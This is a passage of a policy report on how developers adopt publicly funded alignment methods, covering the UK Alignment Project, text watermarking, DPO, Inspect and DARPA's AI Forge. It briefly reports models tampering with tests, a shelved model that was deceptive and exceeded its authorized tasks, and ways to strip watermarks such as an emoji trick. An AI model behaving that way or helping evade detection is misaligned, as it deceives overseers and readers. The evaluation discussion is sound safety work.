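Grantees own what they invent, but the fund receives a free, worldwide license that it can pass on to others, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The fund could therefore let a developer use a patented method without paying, even one that had never contributed. This removes a legal obstacle to adoption, though probably a minor one, since many of the projects will produce papers or code that anyone can use.

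The rules on publication are less clear. Any restrictions depend on the project and the funder, and the institute advises grantees to clarify the requirements with their funder before releasing results. Investors in a start-up might want to keep a valuable method secret, but it would be more worrying if a developer could delay a finding that embarrassed it. The published answers neither give developers this power nor explicitly rule it out.

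### Early demand or a narrower search

Having developers among the funders could supply the early demand that some DARPA programs lacked. A company that helps pay for research presumably has some interest in it, and its staff are more likely to hear about the results. Early contact with developers can also keep grantees from spending years on a method that could never run on a developer's training system.

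But OpenAI's contribution is weak evidence of demand. The $7.5 million it gave was less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the roughly $850 billion valuation investors were about to give the company, whereas the Defense Innovation Unit's military partners pay for most of the work. OpenAI says it wants outsiders to explore ideas that may not fit any one company's plans, while it does its own research on problems that need frontier models and a lot of computing power. It is supporting the field in general and has not promised to use any particular result.

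This distance also makes it less likely that developers are steering the research. The first 60 projects do not look like a list a company would have chosen for itself. They include work by economists at Yale and MIT on how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford project to describe mathematically [how training can produce a dangerously misaligned model]. According to Irving, the big AI companies do hardly any theory of this kind.

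Some of the results could be unwelcome to developers. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is investigating whether corrective training can reliably fix misaligned behavior that emerges after a model's release, or whether more fundamental safeguards are necessary. If corrective training proves unreliable, developers may need more expensive safeguards.

Steering could also happen before anyone applies. Researchers know who backs the fund, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests in *Our priority research areas* that they look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. A researcher who hopes for a second grant, or a job at one of the companies, might avoid proposing a method that would make training much slower. Reviewers would never see that proposal, so the list of winners cannot show how often this happens.

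The fund therefore faces a trade-off. If developers had more say over the projects, they would probably use more of the results, but expensive methods would be the most likely to lose funding. Developers could instead commit to testing the most promising results on their own models, which would create demand without giving them a say in which projects are funded, but the fund's terms include no such commitment.

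In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). At face value, this is about seven times the size of the whole Alignment Project, but the credits cannot pay researchers' salaries.

### The missing second round

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer, but it did not. In *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute later told applicants, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

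By then the fund had lost some of the people who ran it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that in June several members of the institute's alignment team, including Irving, joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to start Resolution (first called Sequent). Irving says he left the institute for family reasons. DARPA's program managers also leave after a few years, but these departures came only about four months after the first awards. The institute can assign other experts to the grantees. It is also due to receive another £120 million from the government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but it is unclear how much of this will go to alignment research.

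Resolution may help some of the fund's projects cross the valley of death. It argues that small nonprofits lack the engineers and computing power to turn theory into methods that work on the largest models, and it plans to do that work with a staff of 40 to 80 and heavy use of AI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a private grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. A small part of the grant will go to researchers elsewhere.

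Irving and his colleagues decided against joining an AI company. They wanted to be free to warn people if alignment proved too difficult, and they thought that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. Because they work outside the companies, they have to ask for access to the best models. They expect developers to keep some of those models private for long periods and to share them only with organizations that have strong security, which few university grantees could afford.

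## Watermarking, direct preference optimization and Inspect: what developers did with three methods

Most of the Alignment Project's grantees are too early in their work for developers to have used it, but developers have had time to use three older methods, all at least partly publicly funded. Text watermarking hides a statistical signal in what a model writes. It was easy to add, but OpenAI held back a working version for years and acted only when a European law required AI-written text to be marked. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way to train a model on people's judgments, was used to train one of the largest open models about a year after the method was published. Some developers build their own safety tests on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

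Only DPO is strictly an alignment method. A watermark helps people find out where a text came from, and Inspect evaluates models without changing them.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed to tilt this draw slightly:

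1. The software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token, and the software makes a new list for the one after that.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about seven. If the two were equally likely before, the model now picks the green one 88 percent of the time. The bonus has little effect where only one token makes sense. After "Barack", the model will almost always write "Obama", even if "Obama" is on the red list. This protects the quality of the writing, but predictable text, such as a standard line of computer code, carries very little watermark signal as a result.

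The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the green list for each token and counts how many tokens are on their list. Someone who knows nothing about the lists will hit them by luck about γT times in a text of T tokens. The detection score measures how far the actual count, G, exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

An unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A text of that length with 90 green tokens therefore scores (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. An unmarked text has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which here means at least 75 green tokens. At that threshold the detector should wrongly flag about three human texts in 100,000.

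If someone then replaces every fourth word, each new word has only a 25 percent chance of being green. So does the word after it, because its list depended on the word that was replaced. This affects half of the text, so the expected count of green words falls from 90 to 70 and the score to about 3.3, which is too low for the detector to flag. A longer text would still be flagged after the same share of replacements, since the score grows with length.

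In the first tests, with these settings and a bonus of 2, the detector caught 99.4 percent of 505 marked texts of about 200 tokens and flagged no human ones. The researchers then had a second language model replace words at random. Replacing 10 percent of them made almost no difference to detection. Replacing 30 percent weakened the watermark more but also made the text much less fluent. A trick already posted online was more worrying. A user asks the chatbot to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. This removes the signal because each word's list depended on an emoji that is no longer there.

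### DARPA's share and Google's version

DARPA helped pay for this work through GARD, its program on attacks against AI systems. The acknowledgements also list the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force's research office, the National Science Foundation, Amazon, Capital One and a philanthropy. With so many funders, nobody can say how much DARPA's money mattered. OpenAI was also already working on text watermarks. In November 2022, two months before the paper appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced that he was studying them with the company. AI companies might well have had text watermarks by now without public money.

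The method is easy to adopt because a developer can add it to a finished model without retraining, and the researchers published their code. But the first large deployment used a different design. Google has watermarked the text its Gemini models write since 2024, according to *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026). Its system, SynthID-Text, also combines a secret key with the preceding words to decide which tokens to favor. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and uses the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament, rather than adding a bonus. In the version meant to preserve quality, the model's probabilities stay the same on average over many keys.

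Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that it had tried watermarking on about 20 million Gemini responses and users rated watermarked and unwatermarked responses about equally. This was much better evidence for a company than 500 texts from a small open model, and only a company with a popular chatbot could have collected it.

No law required Google to do this, but it may have had its own reason. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention that AI-written text on the web tends to make worse training data, so developers want to be able to find and exclude it. A watermark lets a company recognize at least its own output.

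### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI, by contrast, held back its text watermark. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the watermark had been ready for about a year and that the company had argued about it internally for roughly two years. According to the newspaper, it was 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival did not.

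OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to losing customers. It said people could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and it worried that a detector would stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. The first objection was sound, as the emoji trick shows. But the detector would still catch some people who didn't try to hide their use of AI, and Google had accepted the same weakness.

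The EU's AI Act then made the survey result less relevant. Since August 2, 2026, companies that offer generative AI in the EU have had to mark its output, including text, so that machines can detect it, as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't specifically require watermarks, and it exempts tools that only help with standard editing. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, have signed a code of practice on how to comply. Bergmann notes that the EU expects companies that didn't sign to show compliance by other means.

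US states have required less than the EU. California's AI Transparency Act, which doesn't cover text, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Its main duties were due to start on the same day as the EU's.

Anthropic announced its watermark that August and gave the EU law as the reason. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works* says the mark needs no extra tokens, adds no cost and cannot be traced to a person or a conversation. Anthropic did not have to invent much, because its system is based on the method Google DeepMind had published (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*). OpenAI followed on October 5 with its own system, textGrain.

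| Developer | Marks text | Where | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Since 2024 | For all Gemini users | SynthID-Text |
| Anthropic | In models launched since August 2, 2026; older ones to follow | Worldwide | A version of SynthID-Text |
| OpenAI | Rollout announced in October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere, only for API customers who switch it on | textGrain |

The most informative difference in the table is where each company applies the mark. Anthropic says it cannot reliably limit the mark to Europe, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). OpenAI evidently thinks it can, at least roughly, and has declined to make watermarks the default elsewhere because it wants to learn from the European rollout first. That is a reasonable way to introduce an immature technology, but it also leaves ChatGPT's text unmarked by default in markets where no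 law requires its rivals to mark theirs.

The fear of annoying users was justified. Some Claude users said they were canceling their subscriptions, and tools for removing the watermark spread quickly on GitHub. Gruber, a widely read technology writer, objects in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that a writing tool should not give up any clarity to embed hidden clues. Bergmann points out that Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for two years with almost no controversy. The harm to a developer therefore seems to depend less on the watermark than on how many people hear about it. Nobody has published figures on how many customers Anthropic lost.

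### What the deployed watermarks can do

OpenAI's published results are weaker than those from 2023. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. OpenAI allowed one false alarm in 100, a far looser standard than three in 100,000. Detection was substantially worse on mathematical text, as expected where there is little choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17 percent.

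Part of the difference may arise because the 2023 tests used news-like text from a small model that chose its words quite freely. A company that sells its model's writing also has more reason to limit how much a watermark changes it. OpenAI's benchmark scores were similar with and without the watermark, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), so the company seems to have protected quality by accepting weaker detection.

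Most readers cannot check a text for these marks. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations, and *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that the companies tightly control their detectors and keys. On October 7 Google opened a public site for identifying AI-generated content. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as covering Google's tools and those of its partners, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos.

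Developers have a good technical reason to keep their detectors secret, since someone who can query one without limit can test small changes until the mark is gone, or work out which words the key favors. False alarms are another concern, because a teacher with a public detector could accuse a student because of one wrong result. Still, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had hoped that third parties such as social media platforms could run the test. So far the developers have adopted only the part of the idea that the law clearly requires, which is marking the output.

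### Training on preferences without a reward model

Developers adopted DPO much more readily. It replaces part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots follow instructions and decline harmful requests. In RLHF, people first compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. The developer has to run several large models together, and the process is often unstable.

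Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their argument starts from a known result. If the reward for each answer is r, the best possible model under the penalty takes the starting model's probability for that answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Solving this equation for the reward gives

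r = β log(π/π₀) + c

where π is the probability that the best model gives the answer, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and c depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute c in practice, because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the usual model of human preferences needs only the *difference* between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so c cancels out. What remains is a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

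loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Here w is the answer people preferred, l is the one they rejected, and π now refers to the model being trained. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Training averages this loss over all comparisons.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49. Training changes the model more on pairs it ranks wrongly than on pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

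To use direct preference optimization, a developer needs a file of comparisons, the starting model and a few lines of new code. The model doesn't have to generate any text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler and more stable than RLHF.

The experiments were small, with models of up to 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to one written by a person about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for a model trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. That gap is small, but it widened to 36 against 26 percent on news articles, which neither model had trained on. People who compared the two models' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. The simpler method was therefore at least as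 good at this scale, and Rafailov and colleagues left much larger models to future work.

The researchers who developed direct preference optimization (DPO) were all at Stanford, and one was also affiliated with a research institute. They acknowledge a seed grant program run by two Stanford centers, a graduate fellowship for one author, and a grant from the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's research funder, which had also supported the watermark. Another Stanford center provided some of the computing. Public defense money therefore helped fund DPO, but no ARPA-style agency ran a program to produce it, and nobody appears to have planned its transition. The work also used data from industry, as one of the three experiments relied on 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had made public.

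### From Stanford to Llama 3

Meta took DPO from experiments to a commercial product. In its 2024 technical report on Llama 3, a family of models whose weights anyone could download, Meta described six rounds of training on human feedback, each including DPO. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for the largest model in the Stanford experiments. Meta had also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and did better on tests of following instructions.

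The published method needed some changes. Some Llama 3 models began to repeat themselves at the end of an answer or to stop abruptly, and Meta traced this to formatting tokens that appeared in both the preferred and the rejected answer. It excluded those tokens from the loss and added a second term to keep the preferred answers likely. Many prototypes fail because nobody wants to pay for this kind of work. Meta paid because it expected a better model for less money, and it had the engineers and computers to find the fault.

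Other developers took up the method. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering it to customers who wanted to adapt its models to their own preferences. This shows that the company had a working version and thought customers would want it, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

The leading developers publish little about their training, so it is hard to tell how much they still use DPO in 2026. Judging by the more open projects, it has become one stage among several. Meta used only a light round of it for Llama 4 in 2025, after reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its full training recipes, used DPO between supervised training and reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 models later that year.

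Developers turned back to reinforcement learning because of reasoning models, which learn by attempting huge numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check. DPO cannot train a model this way because it uses a fixed set of comparisons. It remains useful where quality is a matter of taste and no automatic check exists.

DPO trains a model to follow whatever preferences are in the training data. A developer can use it to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests or to make it more flattering, so it is not a pure gain for safety.

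### Inspect and the tests built on it

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. It had built Inspect for its own tests of AI models. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver and a scorer. The solver determines how the model attempts the tasks, from a single prompt to a long session with a command line and a web browser. The scorer marks the result, sometimes by exact comparison and sometimes by having another model apply written criteria.

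Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model cheats when it is stuck. The dataset could contain 50 programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The solver would give the model a command line inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The scorer would check whether the model had tampered with the tests that judge its program. Inspect records every step, so the tester can read what the model did. The tester can also run the same test on a rival company's model by changing one setting.

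At least two frontier developers have used it in published work:

- **Anthropic** built Petri, an auditing tool it released in October 2025, on top of Inspect. One AI model plays the part of a user and tries to draw out deception or other bad behavior, and a second model grades the conversations. Anthropic used it to compare its own models with its competitors'.
- **Google DeepMind** published tests of whether a model can act stealthily, and of how well it understands its own situation, as Inspect code in 2025.

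In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, switched from its own software to Inspect for these measurements. Developers and forecasters follow METR's results closely, though it is not a frontier developer itself.

Published uses of Inspect are mostly research and comparisons between models. Companies can ignore the results of even an excellent test, and they rarely disclose which software produced the results behind a release decision. There is no public case of a developer changing such a decision because of a test run in Inspect.

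Inspect has stayed active, unlike Armory, the GARD testbed that became inactive after its main funding ended. The institute needs Inspect for its daily work and so has a strong reason to maintain it, whereas DARPA had no use for Armory once the program was over. Inspect also becomes more useful as more people use it. More than a hundred ready-made tests now exist for it, many contributed by outsiders, and a developer that writes its tests in the same format can share them with the institute and with evaluators such as METR.

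### What made the difference

| | Text watermark | DPO | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the adopter | Little computing, but a risk of losing users | Less than the method it replaced | Staff time to learn it and write tests |
| Commercial benefit | Small | Cheaper training and a more helpful model | Ready-made tests and results that others can repeat |
| Ease of copying | Published method, no retraining | Published method, a few lines of code | Free software |
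| Pressure from law | EU rules since August 2026 | None | EU rules require tests of the most powerful models, but with no particular tool |

All three methods were easy to copy, so ease of copying cannot explain why their paths differed, though it may have been necessary for adoption. A developer could try each of them within days, at little expense and without permission. The same is not true of a new optimizer or of LawZero's proposal for a different kind of AI system.

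DPO and the watermark differ most clearly in their commercial benefit. Meta gained from DPO regardless of what its rivals did. Marking text benefits readers and teachers, while the company that does it gets the complaints. OpenAI's survey suggested that these complaints would be worst if it acted alone. The AI Act removed much of that disadvantage by putting the same duty on every company that sells in Europe. But the law had little to do with the first deployment, since Google had marked Gemini's text for about two years before the rules applied. Some companies may adopt a method without the pressure that others need, because their interests differ slightly or they tolerate complaints better.

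Three cases cannot show how much each factor matters, especially since developers did eventually use something in all three. Most of the many other watermarks and DPO variants that researchers have published never reached a product. The three methods also did not require developers to accept a noticeably weaker model.

The AI Act's success with watermarks may also be hard to repeat for methods used during training. A regulator can ask a company for its detector and test whether the text its models generate carries a mark. No comparable test of a finished model shows how the company trained it, so enforcing a rule that required a particular training method would take inspectors inside the company or heavy reliance on its records.

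## Whether frontier developers would adopt publicly funded alignment methods

Frontier developers have readily used publicly funded methods that cost little and made their products better. They have much less reason to use a method that makes a model safer but also slower, more expensive or less capable. Such a method could stall after a successful demonstration, as many DARPA prototypes did. Only a handful of companies could develop it further, and each might prefer to wait for the others to do so.

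### Why the gap might recur

A frontier developer controls its models' weights, the system that trains them and most of the computing power available for testing new methods. University researchers can show that a method works on an open model with a few billion parameters, but it may not work on a far larger model with different training data, and only the developer can find out. For instance, a small model is usually too weak to deceive its testers in elaborate ways, so testing a method on it reveals little about whether the method prevents such deception. The Air Force could watch Have Blue fly past a radar, whereas a developer considering an alignment method usually has only results from small models.

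Even a method that works at full scale may carry an alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts by using a safety technique. Some of these burdens occur once, such as a longer training run, while others recur with every answer, such as extra computing before the model replies.

As an invented example, suppose a developer's model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost the world $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion in compensation and lost sales. A new training method would cut the chance to 1 percent, saving the world an average of $100 million a year but the developer only $10 million. If the method costs the developer $40 million a year in extra computing, adopting it would leave the world $60 million a year better off and the developer $30 million a year worse off.

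Competition increases the alignment tax, because a two-month delay matters more to a company whose rivals are about to release something better. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the danger of a race to the bottom, in which all developers would be better off if everyone were careful but each sees an advantage in cutting corners. The tax can also be negative. Direct preference optimization saved developers money, so they adopted it without needing to be persuaded.

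Timing is another problem. A four-year program that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be ending about now, and its managers would have chosen their research questions with very different models in mind. ARIA cancelled its £18 million grant partly because of such rapid change. But a general idea can outlast the models its inventors tested it on, as the text watermark and direct preference optimization did.

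Outside researchers also seldom learn whether anyone uses their work. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for model behavior such as producing hate speech. The interviewees were unsure whether developers used their benchmarks as intended, or at all. One had put his benchmark on a popular website for AI models and data and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether any developer had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive because he heard nothing back. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark.

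The interviewees who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own companies' safety decisions. They relied on internal tests, usage records and user complaints. This is reasonable because public benchmark questions tend to end up in training data, and a model trained on them can pass without being safe.

Five people are a very small sample, and Li and colleagues found them mainly through their own contacts and social media. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health and bias, where experts disagree about what counts as harm, so developers may treat other kinds of research differently. But the lack of feedback is probably a wider problem. An official could tell GAO why Navy program offices had turned down a technology, whereas an alignment researcher may never find out that a developer tried their method and rejected it.

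### Known methods left unused

In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries, including staff of several frontier developers, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus statement concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. This conclusion is notable coming from a group made up mostly of researchers, although the rest of the statement lists research they want funded.

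The clearest example is sexual abuse material. The participants thought the science of preventing it was comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles were a lack of common standards and slow adoption. They did not count the preventable incidents or match each one to a method, so this is expert judgment rather than a measurement. The example also applies less well to alignment, because there is no proven but unused method for removing hidden goals from a model.

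Developers' own safety policies follow a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, without any new research.

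These scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. Low scores are also unsurprising because the industry had only just begun to write such policies. On loss of control over AI, most companies described open research questions instead of measures they would take. Public research could help most here, because there was not yet a reliable method for companies to commit to.

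### Why developers might adopt anyway

An unsafe model can be hard to sell. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

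A company that has paid to train a model and then cannot release it has an obvious use for better alignment methods. GAO considered this kind of demand one of the most important factors in DARPA's transitions. But the decision rested on OpenAI's own tests and standards, and OpenAI can look for a remedy itself. The flaws were also ones that customers would notice, since few businesses want an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

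Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that companies fix failures that hurt their business, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service, but are likely to underinvest in expensive basic research on abilities that nobody predicted and on harm that arises when many AI agents interact and nobody is clearly liable. If this is right, commercial demand is strongest for the methods that least need public money, and weaker for methods that address hidden flaws, because a flaw that no test reveals would not reduce a model's sales.

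Software is also easy to copy. Natron needed a new factory to mass-produce its batteries, while a developer can download a published method in seconds. Getting the method to work takes longer, as Meta's engineers found with direct preference optimization. But the developer already has the computers and engineers for this work, whereas ARPA-E's small transistor companies did not have their own factories.

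There are also few companies to persuade. Eight frontier developers sent people to a DARPA workshop in January 2026, and a single program manager could easily know the right person at each. If two or three of them adopted a method, it would affect a large share of all AI use. The small number is also a disadvantage. Nichia, as a newcomer, showed established companies that its light-emitting diodes would sell, but a newcomer with a safer way to train AI could not easily do the same, because it would first have to find enough money to train a frontier model.

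Frontier developers also hire outside researchers, who bring their methods with them and can adapt those methods to the company's own training system. Developers can outbid any university for them. Felstead cites a report that Meta paid more than $200 million to hire one specialist away from Apple. But the public project may lose its leader, and the new employer decides what that person works on.

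A public funder can also spread an alignment method among competing developers with little legal risk, because each can take it from a published paper without talking to the others. Developers worry that sharing methods directly with competitors could get them into trouble under antitrust law, and Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify what was allowed. Felstead thinks that even an unfounded worry could deter companies from sharing.

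Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify the method. A cheap technique that makes an agent follow instructions better would probably spread quickly. A training algorithm that costs 10 percent more and prevents a failure nobody has yet seen in a product would face most of the obstacles that kept formal verification out of weapons for years.

### People and ideas as the main product

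Counting adopted methods may be the wrong way to judge public research, because some of its most useful products are trained people and ideas that others can build on. DARPA's computing research and XAI's way of testing explanations on people are both examples. Kraprayoon proposed a fellowship program, costing around $40 million a year, that would support young researchers in AI security and reliability and let some of them manage small, fast grants.

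This argument can justify almost any program, since even one that fails completely will have trained somebody. A funder could test it by following its grantees for several years and counting how many work on alignment at a developer, a regulator or a research institute. It would also need to follow rejected applicants, as Goldstein and colleagues did with energy startups, because people who apply for alignment grants might have taken such jobs anyway. Some grantees may also use their training to make AI more capable rather than safer.

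AI may also reduce the value of extra researchers. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, described an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for the humans. A company that can run thousands of such models will have less need to hire people from universities. It might also reinvent a publicly funded method before the researchers who developed it finish writing it up.

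Governments would still need people who understand alignment and do not work for a developer. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year. Researchers trained on public grants could work there, even if no developer used the methods they had studied.

### How adoption changes the ranking of research

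A funder that cares about adoption should consider it when choosing projects. Suppose two research agendas would do equal good if developers used the results. One would develop a new training algorithm that makes hidden goals less likely. The other would produce better data for the last stage of training, which developers could add to the data they already have. The numbers in the table are invented.

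| | New training algorithm | Better training data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research succeeds | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that developers use the result if it succeeds | 10% | 50% |
| **Chance that both happen** | **4%** | **10%** |
| Chance that developers would not have done the same without public money | 90% | 30% |
| **Chance that the funding makes the difference** | **3.6%** | **3%** |

When technical promise is multiplied by the chance of adoption, the data project is two and a half times better than the algorithm, even though the algorithm has twice the technical promise. The algorithm would match the data project only if its chance of adoption rose to 25 percent.

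But if developers would gladly adopt a method, they might well have produced it themselves. When this is taken into account, the algorithm is slightly ahead again, though the margin is much too small to trust. ARIA made a similar judgment when it stopped its £18 million grant because it expected developers to achieve much of the planned work anyway.

The second row has to be the chance of adoption *if the research succeeds*. The adoption rate of past alignment research is too low an estimate of this, because most of that research produced nothing a developer could use. A spectacular result might also persuade a company that would ignore a modest one. A funder that relies on the past rate will reject too many ambitious projects.

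In the example, even if the algorithm were certain to work, the chance that the funding made a difference would rise only from 3.6 to 9 percent. Raising the chance of adoption from 10 to 50 percent instead would bring it to 18 percent. Real numbers would be different, but when adoption is the least likely step, a funder may gain more from making it likelier than from improving the research.

### Access to frontier models and the AI Forge program

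Letting outside researchers work on frontier models would make adoption more likely, because developers could not dismiss their results as coming from models that are too small. The US government is trying this. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a DARPA-led program on interpretability (the study of why AI systems behave as they do), control and robustness to attack. According to Breaking Defense, the rationale was that even experts often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake.

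The proposal became AI Forge, which DARPA developed with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. It resembles a consortium that Kraprayoon suggested the month before the plan came out. Companies in that consortium would give researchers computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early results, a share of the rights, and publicly paid researchers working on their problems.

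DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, says that the eight developers at the January workshop helped agree on the research challenges. It promises university teams access to "frontier-scale compute and models". According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, a university submits one five-page proposal, and the best teams present theirs at a pitch day. The winners get 12 months and, in the first round, up to $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing. They are expected to release their results under a license that lets any developer use them.

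This access is more useful for some methods than for others. In the first round, researchers use models through cloud services and ask for credits. This suits one of DARPA's challenges, tracing the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without seeing inside the model. The Pentagon would not need a developer's help to use such a method on the models it buys. Another challenge, finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision, requires a model's weights, which credits for a closed model do not normally include. Researchers can do this work on an open model, but they still have to convince a developer that the result carries over.

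It is too early to judge the results. Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's first request for ideas, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page. In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. By the autumn the first round had closed and DARPA had replaced its original 15 challenges with nine, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months. This keeps the program close to current models, but a team with a 12-month project may finish after DARPA has moved on to other challenges.

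AI Forge also has the weakness the National Academies found in ARPA-E's SWITCHES program. DARPA chose problems without an immediate commercial payoff because companies neglect them, but the lack of payoff also gives companies little reason to use the solutions. DARPA hopes the research will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest. But each project ends with a demonstration to the program's governing council, and the published steps don't include a trial by a developer. The August list of participants named 13 government bodies and no AI company, although DARPA describes the forum as including industry.

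The government bodies may be the more important adopters. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force, for example, could use new tests and monitoring tools on the models they buy, even if no developer changed its training.

### Standards that rise with the research

A common standard reduces the disadvantage of acting alone, because competitors face the same alignment tax. Who writes the standard matters a great deal. In October 2026 the White House launched a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence may allow the industry to set up its own organization for safety and security standards.

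Developers know best what is practical, and a rule that all six accepted would remove much of the pressure to cut corners. But they are unlikely to vote for an expensive method that only some of them can afford. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, a practice that could let everyone's standards fall together.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would have the government set minimum standards instead. A regulator would review the standards regularly, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent research, and could never lower the level of safety they require. A publicly funded method could then come into use after researchers showed that it works and one developer proved it feasible at full scale, because the regulator could make that level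 of safety the minimum for all developers.

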